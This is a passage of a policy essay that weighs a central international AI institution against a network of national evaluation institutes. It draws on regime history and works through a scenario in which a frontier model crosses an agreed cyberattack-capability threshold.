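In *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp tested the idea of a central AI institution against the history of other international regimes. Their first argument, which favours centralisation, is that one institution with clear authority carries more political weight than several with overlapping claims. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. No environmental body had the authority to settle the conflict, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals down only in 2016. For AI, the argument assumes that the leading powers join, because a central body without them would be another institution competing for authority.

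Centralisation can also save money. A single secretariat avoids duplicate work, and a small state can follow one set of meetings more easily than ten. This matters a good deal to countries that send only one person to the biological weapons talks. But centralisation saves money only if older forums close. At the UN, one agency helped launch another AI forum the day after the Global Dialogue ended.

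However, central institutions are slow to create. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. If an AI treaty took as long, its rules would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. Governments can move faster, as they did when they signed the Shanghai organisation's treaty within a year of China's proposal, but that treaty places few obligations on its members.

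Centralized institutions can also be brittle. If an institution's rules become outdated, or industry gains too much influence over it, no other body is ready to take its place. This is a serious risk in AI, where a few companies employ most of the experts. Letting the institution's staff update technical rules themselves would help, but states would have to give up more control at the start.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for every other country, and the United States has since left it twice. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would face the same choice but have less room to compromise, because a weak inspection right may be no better than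 none.

The OECD's work on the G7 code suggests that separate bodies can sometimes coordinate themselves, though the history of hydrofluorocarbons suggests that they can also contradict each other for decades. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, fear that competing regimes, one led by the G7 and the other by China, could split AI standards and disrupt supply chains. A central body would prevent this only if both camps belonged to it.

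Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could do good, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues were more skeptical of a central body. They thought rivalry between states made a powerful new institution unrealistic for the time being, and wanted governments to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. The September signatories partly agree, since they asked UN members to build on what exists. Their proposal goes beyond that of Roberts and colleagues mainly in verification, which no existing body can do across borders.

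### What the Internet comparison supports

Komaitis calls the September demands for testing and evaluation essential but has doubts about the new institution. Komaitis argues that independent expertise is scarce, that governments rely on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, and that a new headquarters wouldn't change that by itself. The alternative proposed is to build expertise in many countries first and connect it afterwards.

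The model for the network is the Internet, which no single organisation runs as a whole. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries manage the numbers that identify networks and devices, and ICANN coordinates critical identifiers such as domain names. These organisations formed as problems arose, and each has a narrow job.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread itself from machine to machine, disrupted large parts of the network, and the response was chaotic. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer emergency response team, opened soon afterwards, but it didn't become a world authority. Companies, universities and governments set up their own teams, and in 1990 they gained a forum, FIRST, for exchanging information across borders.

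For AI, Komaitis wants common standards for testing and reporting, trusted channels for sensitive information, accreditation of institutes that can handle frontier systems securely, and routes to controlled model access. An evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi, where researchers may notice risks in local languages and public services that a Californian tester would miss. The institutes have begun work on the standards through their joint tests, and accreditation would be a useful addition because it gives a country like India or Brazil a clear way to qualify.

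Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet, which weakens the comparison with the Morris worm. The worm ran on the victims' own machines, so any competent engineer could take it apart, while a closed AI model stays on its developer's computers. The comparison works much better for open-weight models, and for incidents like the one in July, when Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

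The other difference concerns incentives. A company that ignores the Internet's technical standards can't connect to everyone else, so it has a strong commercial reason to follow them. But a model that fails a safety test still works and its developer can still sell it, so someone has to make the developer act on the result.

### Can a network verify or compel?

Supporters of a central body can reply that a network has no power of its own. Its members can exchange methods and warnings, but they can't enter a laboratory that refuses them, and a developer can choose to work with the most lenient institute. Rival states are also unlikely to trust each other's results. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American institute's assurance about an American model, and vice versa. Nuclear inspectors partly avoid this problem because they work for an agency that all sides belong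 to.

A central body, like a network, would have no police of its own. Its inspectors could enter a data centre in Texas only if the United States had agreed to let them in and was willing to enforce the agreement. The United States could grant the same rights to a foreign institute. A network can also use its members' domestic powers, and the European AI Office's powers are stronger than those most treaty bodies could expect to be given.

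The underlying dispute is about how states give consent. A state that joins a treaty consents in advance and suffers politically if it breaks its word. In a voluntary network, governments and developers can reconsider their consent each time, and they are most likely to refuse when a result would embarrass them. This is a good argument for binding commitments, but a few countries could make these by agreement without creating a large organisation.

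### A model crosses the threshold

Suppose states have agreed on the threshold mentioned earlier, which a model passes if it can carry out a serious cyberattack on a well-defended company without human help. An American developer runs its own tests on an unreleased model and thinks it may have passed the threshold.

Under a central body that includes every major power, the company reports the finding to the US government, which must notify the body's secretariat. International evaluators test the model at the company's offices, and two teams work separately because the company and its testers may disagree about the result. If the teams confirm the finding, the secretariat informs every member state but withholds details that would help an attacker. The states then meet to decide whether to require safeguards or delay the release, and the US government enforces the decision. Even with full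 membership, a single state can block these measures if it has a veto.

In a network, the company contacts an institute with which it has an agreement, perhaps the British one. The institute tests the model and asks a second institute to repeat the work. The first institute then tells its own government and, if its agreement with the company allows, the other members. Each government decides for itself how to respond. The US government might restrict exports, the EU might demand safeguards before the model goes on sale there, and others might warn their banks and hospitals.

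The table shows what happens if one of the two leading powers stays out.

| Stage | Central body without the United States | Central body without China | Network without the United States | Network without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Fails: evaluators have no right to see the model | Works for this model, but not for a closed Chinese one | May work if the developer agrees and Washington does not forbid it | Works for this model and for Chinese open-weight models after release |
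| Warning | Members know only what the company or Washington tells them | Beijing has no right to a warning | Reaches the partners of any institute that tested the model | Beijing has no right to a warning |
| Decision | Members can only restrict the model in their own markets | Likely to fail: Washington has little reason to delay if a Chinese rival does not | The EU can use its own law; other governments mostly protect themselves | No common decision, as with full membership |

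A central body would take years of treaty negotiations to create, and it would fail at the outset without the United States. A network could still test some American models without American participation, because the British institute deals directly with their developers. But this protection is weak, since a single order from Washington in June 2026 cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

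China's absence does more damage when the decision is whether to delay a model. Evaluators could test the American model and warn most of the world without China, but delaying it would put the developer at a disadvantage against any Chinese company close behind. If the model were Chinese, its developer would face the same problem with American competitors. A network doesn't solve this problem even when both countries belong, because it has no procedure for making a joint decision.

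### Preparing the decision in advance

In March, Chatham House (2026) argued that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Governments strengthened nuclear safety rules after Chernobyl, bank regulation after the financial crisis, and national cyber authorities after the 2017 WannaCry attacks, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. These cases support both sides of the argument over centralisation, since the response to WannaCry was mostly national. The July break-in has so far produced only pledges and proposals, probably because it did little direct harm.

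Governments can prepare for something worse instead of waiting for it. Chatham House suggests drafting crisis arrangements now and leaving disputes over enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until states are ready to bring the arrangements into force. It also proposes using procedures that need no new consensus. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis coordination to financial shocks caused by AI. G7 leaders said in June they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, according to the Australian site iTnews.

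The warning stage in the example is the easiest to prepare, because it requires no inspectors and gives nobody a veto. The Manchester Compact could name a contact in each G20 government and set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for passing on a confirmed threshold result. Washington and Beijing would still disagree about who may test their models, but each would want to hear quickly if the other's companies had built a model that could hack its banks. Each could be sure of receiving such warnings only by promising to give them too.
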